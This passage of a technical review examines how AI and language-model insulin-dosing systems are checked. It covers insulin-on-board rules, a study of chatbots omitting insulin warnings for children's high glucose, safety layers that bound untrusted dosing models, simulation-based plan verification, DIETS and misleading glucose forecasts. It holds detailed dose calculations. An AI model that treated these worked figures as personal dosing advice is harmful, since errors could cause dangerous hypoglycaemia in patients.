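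The Omnipod 5 can give either answer because its calculator tracks insulin from earlier meals separately from insulin from earlier corrections. Pinsker and colleagues explain that it reduces a new correction dose by both kinds, but a new meal dose only by leftover correction insulin. This makes sense because insulin from a recent meal probably still has food to cover, while correction insulin still active when glucose is at target will push glucose too low.

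*AIDCare*, a proof of concept for a clinician-supervised diabetes app, subtracts insulin on board from the whole dose and then applies a maximum. For the 45 g meal at target, assuming that the maximum is high enough, the doses are:

| Calculator | Where the 2 U on board came from | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Any earlier dose | 7 U |
| AIDCare | Any earlier dose | 7 U |
| Li and colleagues' baseline | Any earlier dose | 9 U |
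| Omnipod 5 | An earlier meal | 9 U |
| Omnipod 5 | An earlier correction | 7 U |

If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 20 mg/dL, choosing between 7 U and 9 U changes the result by 40 mg/dL. If the 2 U already in the body were left from a correction, taking 9 U would bring their glucose down to about 70 mg/dL. If the 2 U were still covering breakfast, taking 7 U would leave it at about 150 mg/dL.

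A program that checks doses has to apply the same rule for insulin on board as the device in use. For an Omnipod 5, it needs to know what each earlier bolus was for, not just the total insulin on board. If its rule were stricter than the device's, the program would reject ordinary meal doses, and users would probably learn to ignore it.

Even the right rule may not reproduce the device's suggested dose. The Omnipod 5 can raise a suggested bolus by up to 30% if glucose is rising, or cut it to zero if glucose is falling. The 9 U dose could become as much as 11.7 U, which is more than the language model's mistaken 11 U. Part of this adjustment uses proprietary factors, so an outside program would have to read the suggestion from the device. Pinsker and colleagues tested the trend adjustment in 25 people, who used the ordinary calculator for one week and the adjusted one the next. In the four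 hours after a bolus, time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, with no significant change in time above 180 mg/dL. The study had no control group, but it gives some reason to include the glucose trend in the dose calculation.

### Chatbot advice about a child's high glucose

Each of these calculations starts from a record of recent insulin. A chatbot usually has this record only if someone provides it, and Healey and colleagues tested what happens when a worried parent leaves it out. Their 120 basic prompts asked what to do immediately about a child's high glucose, combining six readings from 250 to 400 mg/dL with 20 descriptions of a child aged 2 to 17. Versions with one of four added phrases, about insulin timing, meal timing or type of treatment, brought the total to 600.

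The researchers sent all 600 prompts to four general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI through the companies' APIs. They also tested 50 of the basic prompts on the Claude and ChatGPT chat services. An answer counted as a potential safety failure if it recommended a correction dose straight away without an adequate warning about insulin already in the body. A warning only about insulin that would be active after the new dose was not considered adequate.

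On the basic prompts, the share of answers that left out the warning ranged from 34.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% (49 of 50) for the ChatGPT chat service. The Claude chat service left it out in 58% of answers. These samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the Claude service runs from 44% to 72%.

The failure rate varied considerably with the context in the prompt. When the prompt mentioned a recent bolus or meal, the models were less likely to recommend an immediate correction, and failures became very rare. When it described a basal-bolus regimen, none of the four models failed more than 38.3% of the time. Healey and colleagues point out that these regimens generally lack the built-in tracking of insulin on board that pumps have, so a warning matters more.

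GPT-5.5 graded the answers, and a human reviewer checked 200 of them. The two agreed closely on which answers were failures, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study measured missing warnings rather than overdoses, and the main uncertainty is what a real parent would do. The prompts were invented, real parents might upload their insulin logs, and a child's care plan often limits how frequently to give insulin.

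The results suggest that the models can use information about insulin on board but often don't request it. Software can fix this fairly easily by requiring the times and amounts of recent doses before allowing any correction dose, and by treating a missing record as unknown rather than zero.

### Fixed rules between the model and the pump

In Sarkar's LLM-T1D, the safety layer, a fixed program between the language model and the pump, checks doses against insulin already in the body. This layer uses the person's insulin sensitivity, total daily insulin and limit on active insulin.

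One rule caps insulin on board, the insulin still active in the body. The program estimates this amount with an exponential decay model, and if a proposed bolus would push it over the cap, the program reduces the bolus to fit. Another rule, a lockout for falling glucose, cancels any bolus and allows only background insulin when glucose is below about 100 mg/dL and falling faster than about 2 mg/dL per minute. At that rate, someone at 100 mg/dL would reach 70 in 15 minutes.

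The lockout would not have prevented the low in the three-correction example, where glucose never fell faster than 1 mg/dL per minute. The cap on active insulin would have prevented it if set low enough. The rules complement each other because the lockout can catch a sudden fall from exercise when there is little active insulin. However, both rules have hard cutoffs. Someone at 105 mg/dL and falling by 3 mg/dL per minute is outside the lockout, although they would be below 70 mg/dL in 12 minutes.

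A separate detector looks for contradictions between the model's text and its recommended dose. Sarkar's example is a very large bolus accompanied by the text "glucose is falling rapidly". If the detector finds a contradiction, the system discards the recommendation, switches to a preset background rate and alerts a person. This can catch garbled output, but not a mistake that the model explains consistently. The 11 U answer would pass, for example, because the formula given with it also led to 11 U.

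The fallback is the preset background rate, which Sarkar also proposes using when the model is unavailable or uncertain. It is a reasonable default because the person needs some insulin at all times, but it isn't always safe. Someone exercising may need less than their usual rate, and someone at 300 mg/dL needs more.

Sarkar describes the layer as formal safety verification that makes the pump "impervious to isolated LLM hallucinations", but the paper contains no proof of this. It lists how often the layer intervened as one of its measures but gives no figure, so readers can't tell from the simulations how much the rules contributed. Glucose still went below 40 or above 600 mg/dL in some simulations.

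### Limiting one dosing model with a simpler one

A fixed cap doesn't adjust to how much insulin the person currently needs. In GlucOS, Venugopalan and colleagues instead compare an untrusted dosing model with a simple trusted one. The untrusted model can be of any kind, including a neural network that predicts meals and gives insulin early. The trusted model is a proportional-integral-derivative controller that responds only to measured glucose and recorded insulin.

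The comparison assumes that all correct dosing algorithms give about the same total insulin over a long enough period, because food determines most of the need. A good predictive model gives about the same amount earlier. GlucOS therefore lets the untrusted model's running total exceed the trusted model's by up to three hours' worth of background insulin.

Every five minutes, each model proposes a delivery rate for the next 30 minutes. The system adds up how much the untrusted model has exceeded the trusted model over the past three hours, and limits any further excess to what remains of the allowance. Suppose a person's background rate is 1 U per hour, so their allowance is 3 U, and the untrusted model has already exceeded the trusted model by 2.5 U. For the next half hour, the trusted model proposes 0.2 U and the untrusted model proposes 2 U. The pump gives 0.7 U, which is the trusted model's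 0.2 U plus the 0.5 U left in the allowance.

If the predicted meal never comes, the glucose the body produces should offset the extra insulin over the next three hours, provided the pump withholds its usual background insulin. Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a wrong prediction could still cause low blood glucose. For someone whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit, 3 U would lower it by 120 mg/dL.

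They tested the limit on 21 virtual patients. With a good predictive model and no limit, time in range averaged 88.4%. When they multiplied that model's doses by ten, the patients spent all their time below 70 mg/dL, which would probably have been fatal. With the limit in place, the tenfold model kept them in range 78.2% of the time. The paper doesn't report how much of the other 21.8% was low glucose, which matters most after an overdose.

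The limit reduced the predictive model's average time in range only slightly, to 86.8%, still above the 82.5% for the trusted model alone. Adolescents, however, lost nearly all the benefit of the predictive model. Their time in range was 82.0% with the trusted model, 85.2% with the predictive model and 82.4% with the predictive model under the limit.

The method would need changes before it could check a language model's meal plan. GlucOS applies the allowance to automated delivery. A controller that responds only to measured glucose would count a 9 U bolus for a meal that hasn't started as a 9 U excess. The program would need a separate allowance for announced food, and would then depend on the announcement being true.

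#### When the trusted model is wrong

The trusted model can fail too, because it relies on settings such as insulin sensitivity. GlucOS has a check, called the biological invariant, that compares the calculated change in glucose over the past 30 minutes with the change the sensor recorded. If glucose has fallen by over 30 mg/dL more than expected, the system stops insulin delivery. If the mismatch lasts more than two hours, it alerts the user and switches to manual dosing.

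This check can detect changes that no cap on insulin would, such as when going for a run doubles the effect of each unit. The researchers could not test it in simulation because the available simulators didn't model such changes. In 90 days of one user's data, the check's condition was violated 9% of the time. The longest violation lasted 65 minutes, and in the one week the researchers reviewed by hand, exercise explained all five of the longer episodes.

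#### Seven users and 31 proved properties

Seven people used GlucOS in daily life, but only one used it to deliver insulin. This user, whom the paper calls Bob, began in November 2023 with the trusted model and added the neural network at the end of January 2024. In the first full week with the network, his time in range was 97.2%, up from 96.3%, and his time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.67% to zero. The system used the trusted model's command 27% of the time and the network's 40% of the time. The two agreed the rest of the time. By July 2025, he had replaced the network with a rule-based model similar to OpenAPS.

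The other six were students who received only alerts. The app fitted a straight line to the last 20 minutes of sensor readings and warned them if the line would cross into hypoglycaemia within 15 minutes. Over two months, their average time below 70 fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. There was no comparison group, and none of the seven had a language model controlling their insulin. The deployment shows that one person could live with the system for a long period, but it can't show how often a rare dangerous failure would occur.

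Venugopalan and colleagues also proved 31 properties of eight functions in the dosing software, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One property is that the system's small automatic boluses are at least 4.2 minutes apart. Another is that the software sets the background rate to zero if current or predicted glucose is at or below a shut-off threshold. They found nine bugs, seven of which involved commands with invalid values, such as a negative dose or a duration of zero seconds. All nine were in supporting code such as user settings, which ordinary testing can easily neglect, and none were in the core dosing algorithms.

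The proofs have two main gaps. They apply to a Dafny version of the app, which the researchers translated by hand, line by line, from Swift, with matching tests to catch differences. The researchers also assumed that the sensor is never more than 10% wrong and the pump never more than 1%. The proof of the biological invariant therefore doesn't cover a sensor like the biased one in one of Li and colleagues' simulated cases, which read about 94 mg/dL when a fingerstick gave 50.

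### What dose limits miss

Most dose limits are maximums, so a plan that gives no insulin will pass them. Too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, which can kill within days. In DiabAgent's leaking-pump simulation, the virtual patient spent no time below 70 mg/dL but only 11% of three days between 72 and 144 mg/dL. GlucOS is a partial exception because it also limits how far a model's dosing can fall below the trusted model's. When the researchers cut the predictive model's doses to a tenth, the three virtual patients they plotted still spent over 70% of the time in range. A program without a trusted model could at least raise an alarm when glucose stays high and the plan keeps withholding insulin.

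Limits on insulin are unreliable when the personal settings behind them are wrong. In the three-correction example, the 2.5 U cap worked because each unit lowered glucose by 40 mg/dL. If each unit actually lowered it by 80 mg/dL, the first 1.5 U dose would already be slightly more than the person needed, but the cap would allow more insulin and every dose would pass the program's checks. Comparing predicted with actual glucose can reveal the error, but only after some of the insulin has acted.

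The record of past doses can understate or overstate the insulin in the body. If someone takes 4 U with an insulin pen and doesn't enter it, the program will leave it out of its calculation and may approve another dose on top of it. If an infusion site leaks and only 15% of a recorded 4 U dose reaches the body, the person has received 0.6 U, and a cap on active insulin may then block a correction they need. The program should ask for a fingerstick and a check of the infusion site rather than raise the cap, since the site may start working again.

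Even with correct settings and records, a limit applied at the moment of dosing doesn't predict how glucose will move over the following hours. *KnowSafe* (2023) tested how much prediction adds, using simulated artificial pancreas systems with deliberate faults and attacks. Safety rules alone successfully dealt with 50.9% of the hazards, and a purely data-driven method dealt with 52.7%. Combining rules with learned predictions of the patient's glucose raised the figure to 92.8%.

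## Checking a whole plan by simulating the patient

A lunch bolus, an afternoon correction and a lower overnight target may each be reasonable but together cause low glucose at 2 am. A program can check for this in advance by running the whole plan on a mathematical model of the person to predict their glucose. If the prediction is unsafe, the language model can generate another plan. Banerjee and Gupta tested this method, called forward simulation, on plans for 122 situations.

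### From a request to an approved plan

The user types a request, such as how to prepare for exercise, and supplies a record of recent glucose and insulin data. The loop then has six steps:

1. A program fits a model of how insulin moves through the body to the record. This gives a few numbers that describe the person.
2. A fine-tuned language model, Llama 2, uses those numbers to predict the person's state over the coming hours.
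3. Google's Bard chatbot turns the prediction and the request into a plan.
4. A simulator runs the plan for 24 hours on a virtual patient with the same numbers, and a program calculates the percentage of glucose values below 70 mg/dL.
5. If the result is under 4%, the plan counts as safe. Otherwise a person types the result into the chat, along with the number of entries in the plan, and asks for a new one.
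6. If two rounds of feedback don't produce a safe plan, the AID system goes into a fail-safe mode, which shuts off the automation and leaves the user to take over.

The last step is questionable because the language model's failure to find a plan doesn't mean the certified controller has failed. A better fallback would be to discard the plan, leave the controller running on its current settings and warn the user that there is no tested plan for the situation.

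### Estimating the person's model

The first step, model recovery, uses equations for insulin from the Bergman minimal model, a standard simplified description of glucose and insulin:

dy/dt = z

dz/dt = −2k₁z − k₁²y + k₁²u

d(iob)/dt = −n·iob + p₁(y + I_b)

Here u is the insulin delivered, and y and z are internal quantities that nobody can measure. The first two equations restate the two-compartment model from the previous section, with y as the rate at which insulin leaves the second compartment. The number k₁ sets how fast it leaves, n sets how fast insulin clears, p₁ scales the effect of y, and I_b is a constant baseline.

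Banerjee and Gupta estimated k₁, n and p₁ with SINDY-MPC, a method for finding a simple set of equations that fits a recording. They used data from ten people on Control-IQ and from 24 pregnant women with type 1 diabetes. The average k₁ was 0.098 in the first group and 0.072 in the pregnant women, a statistically significant difference. When they replayed the recorded days through the fitted models, the typical glucose error was 11 mg/dL for the first group and 13 mg/dL for the pregnant women.

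These errors are small, but a replay uses the insulin the person actually took. The simulator is used to check plans with different doses, and a replay is weaker evidence of its accuracy for those.

Parameter estimates can be wrong even when the data come from a simulator and the true values are known. In an earlier test by Banerjee and colleagues, a neural network recovered k₁ and n almost exactly but overestimated p₁. The true value of p₁ was 0.028, but the network estimated 0.040 from overnight data (43% too high) and 0.036 from evening data (29% too high).

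The recovered k₁ is also surprising. If it is a rate per minute, like n and p₁, insulin action would peak about 10 minutes after a dose, whereas the curves in the previous section peak at 65 to 75 minutes. Only 2% of the dose would be left under the skin after an hour.

The equations above have no term for glucose, so the researchers put the recovered numbers into the UVA/Padova simulator, an FDA-accepted model of type 1 diabetes. That simulator has its own equations for insulin absorption, and the researchers don't explain how the numbers fit into them. If the simulated insulin acted that fast, doses an hour apart would hardly overlap, and plans that cause stacking in real people would look safe in the simulator.

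#### A reference answer that doesn't fit the model

Banerjee and Gupta also used worked examples to teach the chatbots about insulin. In one example, they gave k₁ = 0.09, n = 0.142 and p₁ = 0.02, asked how much of a 2 U bolus remains after 30 minutes, and supplied the answer, 1.2 U.

With two-compartment absorption, k₁t is 0.09 × 30 = 2.7, so the amount left is:

2 × (1 + 2.7) × e^(−2.7) ≈ 0.5 U

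The third equation doesn't give 1.2 U either. The example has no value for the baseline term, and without that term the equation gives less than 0.04 U. The 1.2 U figure is also too low for ordinary rapid-acting insulin, since a curve that peaks at 75 minutes leaves about 1.9 U.

The same figure, 1.2 U, is the listed correct answer to a test question about 2 U taken two hours earlier. This answer is realistic for ordinary insulin, but nobody can check it against the model because the question gives the diffusion coefficient in U/kg/hr, which is not a unit for a rate like k₁.

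A printed example from the fine-tuning data has a related problem. Its insulin on board falls to 90% of the dose and levels off there, but under the two-compartment formula, insulin on board always falls towards zero.

These errors make some of the study's scores hard to interpret. On questions about insulin over time, fine-tuned Llama 2 scored 83.3%, and three unmodified models each scored 25%. If other reference answers were wrong in the same way, a model that did the calculation correctly would have lost marks.

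### What counts as a safe day

The 4% limit comes from clinical practice. According to *Time in range*, an international consensus recommends that most people with diabetes spend less than 4% of their time below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54. Over 24 hours, 4% is 57.6 minutes. A sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day, so at most 11 can be below 70.

Banerjee and Gupta state this criterion and then write it as "G glucose > 70" in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on values that change over time. G stands for "globally", meaning at every moment, so the formula permits no time below 70 and doesn't match the requirement in the text. In 2024, Banerjee and colleagues had written the formula as G(TBR < 4%), where TBR is time below range. That version keeps the 4% but relies on a separate program to calculate the percentage.

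An STL formula can give a score as well as a pass or fail. The score, called robustness, is positive when the signal meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't, and its size shows by how much. For "always above 70", it is the lowest glucose value of the day minus 70. *A Logic-Based Learning Approach to Explore Diabetes Patient Behaviors* (2019) gives a two-sided version, in which glucose must stay between 70 and 180. Its score is the smaller of the two margins, so a day that ranges from 82 to 175 scores 5.

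Standard STL can't add up separate periods of time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, added an operator, C, that counts how many readings meet a condition. They used an artificial pancreas as an example and wrote the 4% rule like this, where x is glucose:

¬C(x < 70), with a threshold of 0.04 × 288 = 11.52 readings

The symbol ¬ means "not", so the formula is true if fewer than 11.52 readings are below 70. Its robustness is the 12th-lowest reading minus 70, because the day passes exactly when that reading is at least 70.

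Two simplified days illustrate the difference between the criteria. Glucose stays at 65 mg/dL for 50 minutes, or ten readings, on the first day and at 40 mg/dL for the same time on the second. On both days, the next-lowest value is 80 mg/dL, which occurs in several readings.

| Criterion | 50 minutes at 65 | 50 minutes at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Always above 70 | Fails (−5) | Fails (−30) |
| Under 4% of the day below 70 | Passes (+10) | Passes (+10) |
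| Under 1% of the day below 54 | Passes (+11) | Fails (−14) |

The 4% rule gives both days the same score, although the second is far more dangerous. The American Diabetes Association classes readings from 54 to just under 70 mg/dL as level 1 hypoglycaemia and readings below 54 as level 2. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*, a survey of hospital alert limits, associates 54 mg/dL with impaired brain function. Adding the 1% rule to the simulation would catch the second day with little extra computation, since the program already has the glucose values. That rule still allows two readings below 54, however low they are, so the program also needs a minimum that no reading may fall below.

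A rule that glucose must always stay above 70 mg/dL would be too strict for many people. Banerjee and Gupta's approved plans averaged 3% of the day below 70, so a typical one would break that rule. Their results are therefore evidence only about the 4% rule.

The rule also sets no upper limit on glucose, so a plan that gave no insulin could pass it. Chen and colleagues add the requirements that glucose be above 180 for less than 25% of the day and between 70 and 180 for at least 70%.

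The right limits also depend on the person. *Time in range* gives a limit of 1% of the time below 70 for frail patients. For pregnancy with type 1 diabetes, it gives a target range of 63 to 140, with less than 4% of the time below it and less than 25% above. A third of Banerjee and Gupta's unusual situations involved pregnancy. Their lower limit for these was stricter than the consensus, but they didn't test for the high glucose that the pregnancy targets are meant to prevent.

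#### Where the day begins and ends

Checking each calendar day separately can miss a long episode of low glucose. If glucose is low for the 50 minutes before midnight and the 50 minutes after, both days pass, although the person has been low for 100 minutes in a row. Chen and colleagues deal with this by applying the rule to a sliding 24-hour window. A program that replans each day should include the previous day's readings, or each new plan will allow another 57 minutes of low glucose regardless of the day before.

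Insulin taken near the end of a plan has most of its effect after the plan ends. A simulation that stops at midnight will miss most of the effect of an 11 pm correction dose. The simulation should run for several hours past the last dose.

A simulation can stop early once the plan has broken a limit. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, glucose was above 180 during three periods, lasting 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The limit was 360 minutes in total, so their program could reject the day at about 8:55 pm, during the third period. Over 100 simulated days, early stopping saved an average of 17.5% of the simulation time.

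### How many plans passed

Banerjee and Gupta gave the language models 20 ordinary situations and 102 unusual ones. In an ordinary one, a person visiting Chicago wants three meals a day that keep their average glucose steady. The unusual ones covered exercise, pregnancy and sudden changes of plan in equal numbers. In one of these, a person who has followed the plan all day wants a piece of tiramisu at 6 pm.

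| System | Safe plans, ordinary | Safe plans, unusual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini alone | 20% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 25% | 30.4% |
| Llama 2 alone | 50% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuned Phi 2 with verifier | 90% | 69.6% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 with verifier | 100% | 91.2% |

The best system found safe plans in all 20 ordinary situations and 93 of the 102 unusual ones. The ordinary set is small, so the 95% confidence interval for its 100% success rate extends down to 83%. The system's plans were also shorter, averaging six entries in unusual situations, compared with eight or nine for the models working alone.

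The three models tested alone are old by late 2026, and nobody ran o4-mini or Gemini with the verifier, so the table is weak evidence about how often current models write unsafe plans. It better supports the claim that a language model's plans need checking, since even the best of the three failed in half of the ordinary situations.

### What each part of the loop contributed

The researchers also removed one part of the Llama 2 system at a time:

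| Version | Safe plans, ordinary | Safe plans, unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 100% | 91.2% |
| Without feedback on plan length | 100% | 87.2% |
| Without the worked examples about insulin | 85% | 81.4% |
| Without the safety verifier | 75% | 61.8% |
| Without fine-tuning | 100% | 39.2% |

In unusual situations, fine-tuning made the largest difference. Without it, the system with a verifier found a safe plan in 40 of the 102 situations, one fewer than Llama 2 alone. Feedback that a plan had failed didn't help a model produce a better one if the model had too little information about the person's body.

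The verifier was still useful in that version because, besides guiding the search for a plan, it can stop bad plans from reaching the person. When Llama 2 worked alone, 60% of its plans were unsafe, and nothing would have stopped the user from carrying them out. The verifier would have rejected them. As long as the simulator is right, this protection works regardless of the quality of the language model.

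Removing the feedback on plan length also made plans slightly less safe, which is less expected. Banerjee and Gupta suggest this may be because longer plans contain more insulin doses.

#### Retries and fallbacks

The complete system needed no feedback in 84% of ordinary situations and 67% of unusual ones. The average number of feedback messages was 0.2 in ordinary situations and 0.81 in unusual ones, and the fallback rates were 3% and 8.4%. Producing a new plan took an average of 62 seconds, which is fast enough for most meals because even glucose falling by 2 mg/dL per minute drops only about 2 mg/dL in that time.

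Some of these numbers are inconsistent. If 33% of unusual situations needed feedback and the overall average was 0.81 messages, the situations that needed feedback averaged about 2.5 messages each, which exceeds the stated limit of two rounds. Some messages may have been reminders, since the researchers report that all the models forgot earlier parts of the conversation.

A more serious concern is that the fallback rates may contradict Banerjee and Gupta's claim that any plan is safe if the system isn't in fail-safe mode. The Phi 2 system failed to find a safe plan in 30.4% of unusual situations but went into fail-safe mode in only 11.2%. Either the two figures come from different runs, or the system let some unsafe plans through.

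A person also typed in all the feedback and could have given the model useful hints without intending to, so an automatic version might do worse. More detailed feedback might improve its results. The percentage of time below 70 doesn't show which entry to change, whereas a message such as "glucose reaches 58 at 1:40 am, after the 10 pm correction" does.

### More insulin and fewer lows

Banerjee and Gupta compared glucose under three methods. The figures after ± are the reported spreads.

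| | Manual use | Language model, ordinary situations | Language model with verifier, unusual situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 78.2% ± 21.1 | 81.2% ± 18 | 81% ± 12 |
| Time below 70 | 4.4% ± 4.2 | 8.8% ± 1.1 | 3% ± 2 |
| Correction bolus | 5.4 U ± 4.2 | 5.6 U ± 3.1 | 11.6 U ± 2 |
| Glucose target (mg/dL) | 105 ± 12 | 100 ± 10 | 75 ± 13 |

Without the verifier, the language model's plans led to about two hours a day with glucose below 70 mg/dL, twice as much as with manual use. With the verifier, this fell to 43 minutes a day. Time in range hardly changed.

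In the last column, the plans produced fewer lows than manual use, even though they used twice as much correction insulin and a target 30 mg/dL lower (which most pumps would reject). Both changes would normally cause more lows.

The new actions that Banerjee and Gupta credit to the model are only one possible explanation. The columns cover different situations, so the comparison isn't controlled, and the plans may have included more food. The simulated insulin may also have acted too fast. If a dose wears off within an hour, a controller can recover from a low target much more easily than it could in a real person. Running the same plans with insulin that peaks at 75 minutes would test this.

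### When the planner and the simulator share a mistake

The loop uses the recovered numbers twice, to shape the plan and to define the virtual patient on whom the simulator tests it. If the numbers are wrong, the plan and the test will be wrong in the same direction.

Suppose the recovered model implies that one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, but it actually lowers it by 60. Their glucose is 230 mg/dL and their target is 110, so the plan gives (230 − 110) ÷ 40 = 3 U. The simulator also uses 40, so it predicts that their glucose will fall to 110. In reality, the 3 U lowers it by 180, to 50 mg/dL.

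Running the simulation with a range of sensitivities will reveal this, but repeating it with the same numbers never will. If the program also tries a sensitivity of 60, it will find the low and show that the dose should be smaller. A dose of 2.6 U would leave the person at 126 mg/dL if the model is right and at 74 if the true sensitivity is 60. If the model is right, the smaller dose leaves glucose only 16 mg/dL higher than the original dose would, though protecting against a wider range of sensitivities would raise it more.

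Developers of conventional algorithms already test on varied patients. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) compares two versions of a dosing algorithm on 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Meals and sensor noise were the same for both versions, so any difference in glucose came from the algorithm. The simulator's default settings were too aggressive for several of the patients, which shows that settings that suit one virtual patient can harm another. A plan for one person should be safe for every simulated version of that person that fits their data, though it doesn't have to be safe for other people.

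Some errors come from events that the simulator leaves out. Banerjee and Gupta list inputs to their simulator for meals, boluses, starting glucose, duration and personal settings, but none for exercise. A third of the unusual situations in their study involved exercise, and they don't explain how the simulator represented it. If it simulated only the snack and the doses, a "safe" result in those cases is little evidence that the plan was safe.

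Retries can increase the chance that a flawed check approves an unsafe plan. Suppose a simulator wrongly approves 5% of unsafe plans, and a language model keeps producing unsafe plans for a difficult situation. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false approval is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Limiting retries therefore improves safety as well as saving time. A second simulator, built on different equations and used only on the final plan, would also help because the language model would have had no chance to adapt to its errors.

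### DIETS: checking doses with a forecast

*DIETS* (Zeng, Ji and Zhou, 2024) describes a similar loop that replaces the simulated patient with a neural network trained to forecast glucose. The user describes a meal in ordinary language, and GPT-4o estimates its carbohydrate, protein, fat and calories. A separate neural network then proposes eight bolus doses, one every 15 minutes for two hours, to reach glucose levels the user has chosen.

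The forecasting network predicts glucose over the same two hours. If any value is below 70 or above 180, the system sends the doses and the forecast to a language model, which suggests new doses. The prompt includes guidance that high glucose may need more insulin and low glucose less. The system then makes a new forecast, and the cycle repeats until every predicted value is from 70 to 180.

This criterion is stricter than the 4% rule because a single low value fails the plan. But a two-hour forecast is too short to show the full effect of the insulin. The last dose comes 15 minutes before the forecast ends, and about 98% of that dose has yet to act when it does.

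In the three-correction example from the previous section, even a perfect two-hour forecast made at 10 pm would show only a smooth fall to 100 by midnight. DIETS would approve the third dose, and the low would come about an hour after the forecast ended.

If a patient's glucose starts at 250, every plan fails the upper limit, because no dose can bring glucose below 180 within 15 minutes. Each failure leads to a prompt suggesting more insulin, and Zeng and colleagues describe no limit on the number of attempts and no fallback. A better rule would allow time for glucose to come down and cap the total dose in the meantime.

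#### What the tests of DIETS measured

Zeng and colleagues tested the parts separately on stored records. They didn't test the language model's revised doses or report how often the complete loop produced a safe plan.

The dosing network's average error was 0.064 U per 15-minute slot on records from Shanghai, less than half that of any other method. Most slots contain no bolus, which keeps the average low. Someone who takes three 5 U boluses a day has a bolus in only three of 96 slots, so a program that always predicted zero would have an average error of just 0.16 U. The error was also measured against the doses people had actually taken, and the training records included periods of high and low glucose, so a new dose that matches those doses isn't necessarily safe.

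The forecasts had an average error of 16 mg/dL on the Shanghai records and 20 mg/dL on records from Ohio. A forecast of 75 would pass the check, but an average error could put the true value below 60. The system could allow for this by requiring a forecast of at least about 90.

DIETS makes a forecast in 17 milliseconds, so a program could use it to test hundreds of variations of a plan in the time Banerjee and Gupta's system takes to write one.

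### Forecasts that get the effect of insulin backwards

A forecast can be accurate on average but useless for choosing a dose. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, trained several forecasting models on simulated days of Control-IQ use. They then changed the insulin plan while keeping the person and meals the same, and compared each model's prediction with the simulator's result four hours later.

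When background insulin changed, six of the seven models predicted the right direction of glucose change in fewer than 10% of cases. They usually forecast that more insulin would raise glucose. The seventh couldn't respond to insulin at all. The six models did better on boluses, getting the direction right in 48% to 86% of cases.

The likely cause is the data. An AID system gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so high insulin and high glucose occur together in ordinary records. In the simulated records, the correlation between background insulin and later glucose was +0.45, but it was −0.93 when the researchers changed the insulin themselves. A model that learns from the records alone can associate more insulin with higher glucose and miss that insulin lowers it.

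Predicting the right direction wasn't enough to choose a good dose either. The researchers gave each model 14 bolus options and measured the risk from high and low glucose over four hours. The best model picked the lowest-risk option in 31% of cases, while always using the same option, chosen with hindsight, would have done so in 47.5%. Namazi and Shakeri caution that the four-hour limit may have favoured large doses by leaving out later lows.

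They also tested hypoglycaemia warnings on records from four clinical trials, with the warnings set to produce about two false alarms a day. On average, the models gave at least 15 minutes' warning of only 50% of lows that began within half an hour of a bolus, compared with 68% of other lows. This weakness matters for DIETS, which relies on the forecast to estimate the effect of boluses.

Namazi and Shakeri didn't test the DIETS forecaster, and DIETS changes only boluses, where the models they tested did better. But the forecaster's training records have a similar bias, since people also take insulin when their glucose is high or about to rise. If the forecaster had learned that insulin raises glucose, it would approve extra insulin for someone whose glucose was going low.

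A physiological simulator avoids this error because its equations make insulin lower glucose, but it can still get the size and timing of the effect wrong. Before relying on either kind of model, developers can test it by adding 1 U of insulin to a plan, changing nothing else, and checking whether the predicted glucose ends up lower by about the person's insulin sensitivity factor once the insulin has finished acting. The controller's automatic adjustments have to stay fixed during the test, or they will hide part of the effect.

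## Meals that are misjudged, delayed or cancelled

A simulation tests the meals written in a plan, but the person may eat something else, eat late or not eat at all. Meals are the hardest event to check because insulin is usually delivered before the meal, when nobody can be certain what the person will eat. The carbohydrate count is an estimate, and even a correct count doesn't show when the carbohydrate will reach the blood, because fat and protein slow digestion.

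### A 6 U dose without lunch

Suppose a person is about to eat a lunch containing 60 g of carbohydrate. Their glucose is 110 mg/dL, their carbohydrate ratio is 10 g per unit, and one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL. They take 60 ÷ 10 = 6 U. Each gram of carbohydrate raises their glucose by 40 ÷ 10 = 4 mg/dL, so the lunch would raise it by 240 mg/dL and the insulin would lower it by the same amount.

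If the person never eats the lunch, the 6 U of insulin can still lower glucose by 240 mg/dL, more than twice their current level. If they eat half of it, the extra 3 U is enough to lower glucose by 120 mg/dL.

| Carbohydrate eaten | Excess insulin | Fall it can cause (mg/dL) | Sugar needed to stay at 70 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 g | 0 U | 0 | None |
| 45 g | 1.5 U | 60 | 5 g |
| 30 g | 3 U | 120 | 20 g |
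| None | 6 U | 240 | 50 g |

The pump can help by pausing background insulin. At 1 U per hour, a two-hour pause offsets as much insulin as 20 g of sugar would, but it works more slowly, so the person still needs sugar early on.

They also have less time than the size of the dose suggests. With the two-compartment curve used earlier, which peaks at 75 minutes, glucose falls below 70 about 55 minutes after the dose if no food arrives. Many people take the insulin 15 minutes before the planned meal, in which case glucose falls below 70 once lunch is about 40 minutes late.

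A slowly absorbed meal can cause low glucose even when the carbohydrate count is exactly right. If the 60 g reaches the blood evenly over six hours, roughly as it might after a very fatty meal, the insulin acts faster than the carbohydrate arrives. Glucose falls to about 64 after three hours, then climbs back as the rest of the carbohydrate is absorbed.

Too little insulin for a meal is easier to correct than too much. If the person eats 90 g after a dose for 60 g, glucose ends up 120 mg/dL too high, and they or the controller can add insulin.

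### How far off carbohydrate estimates are

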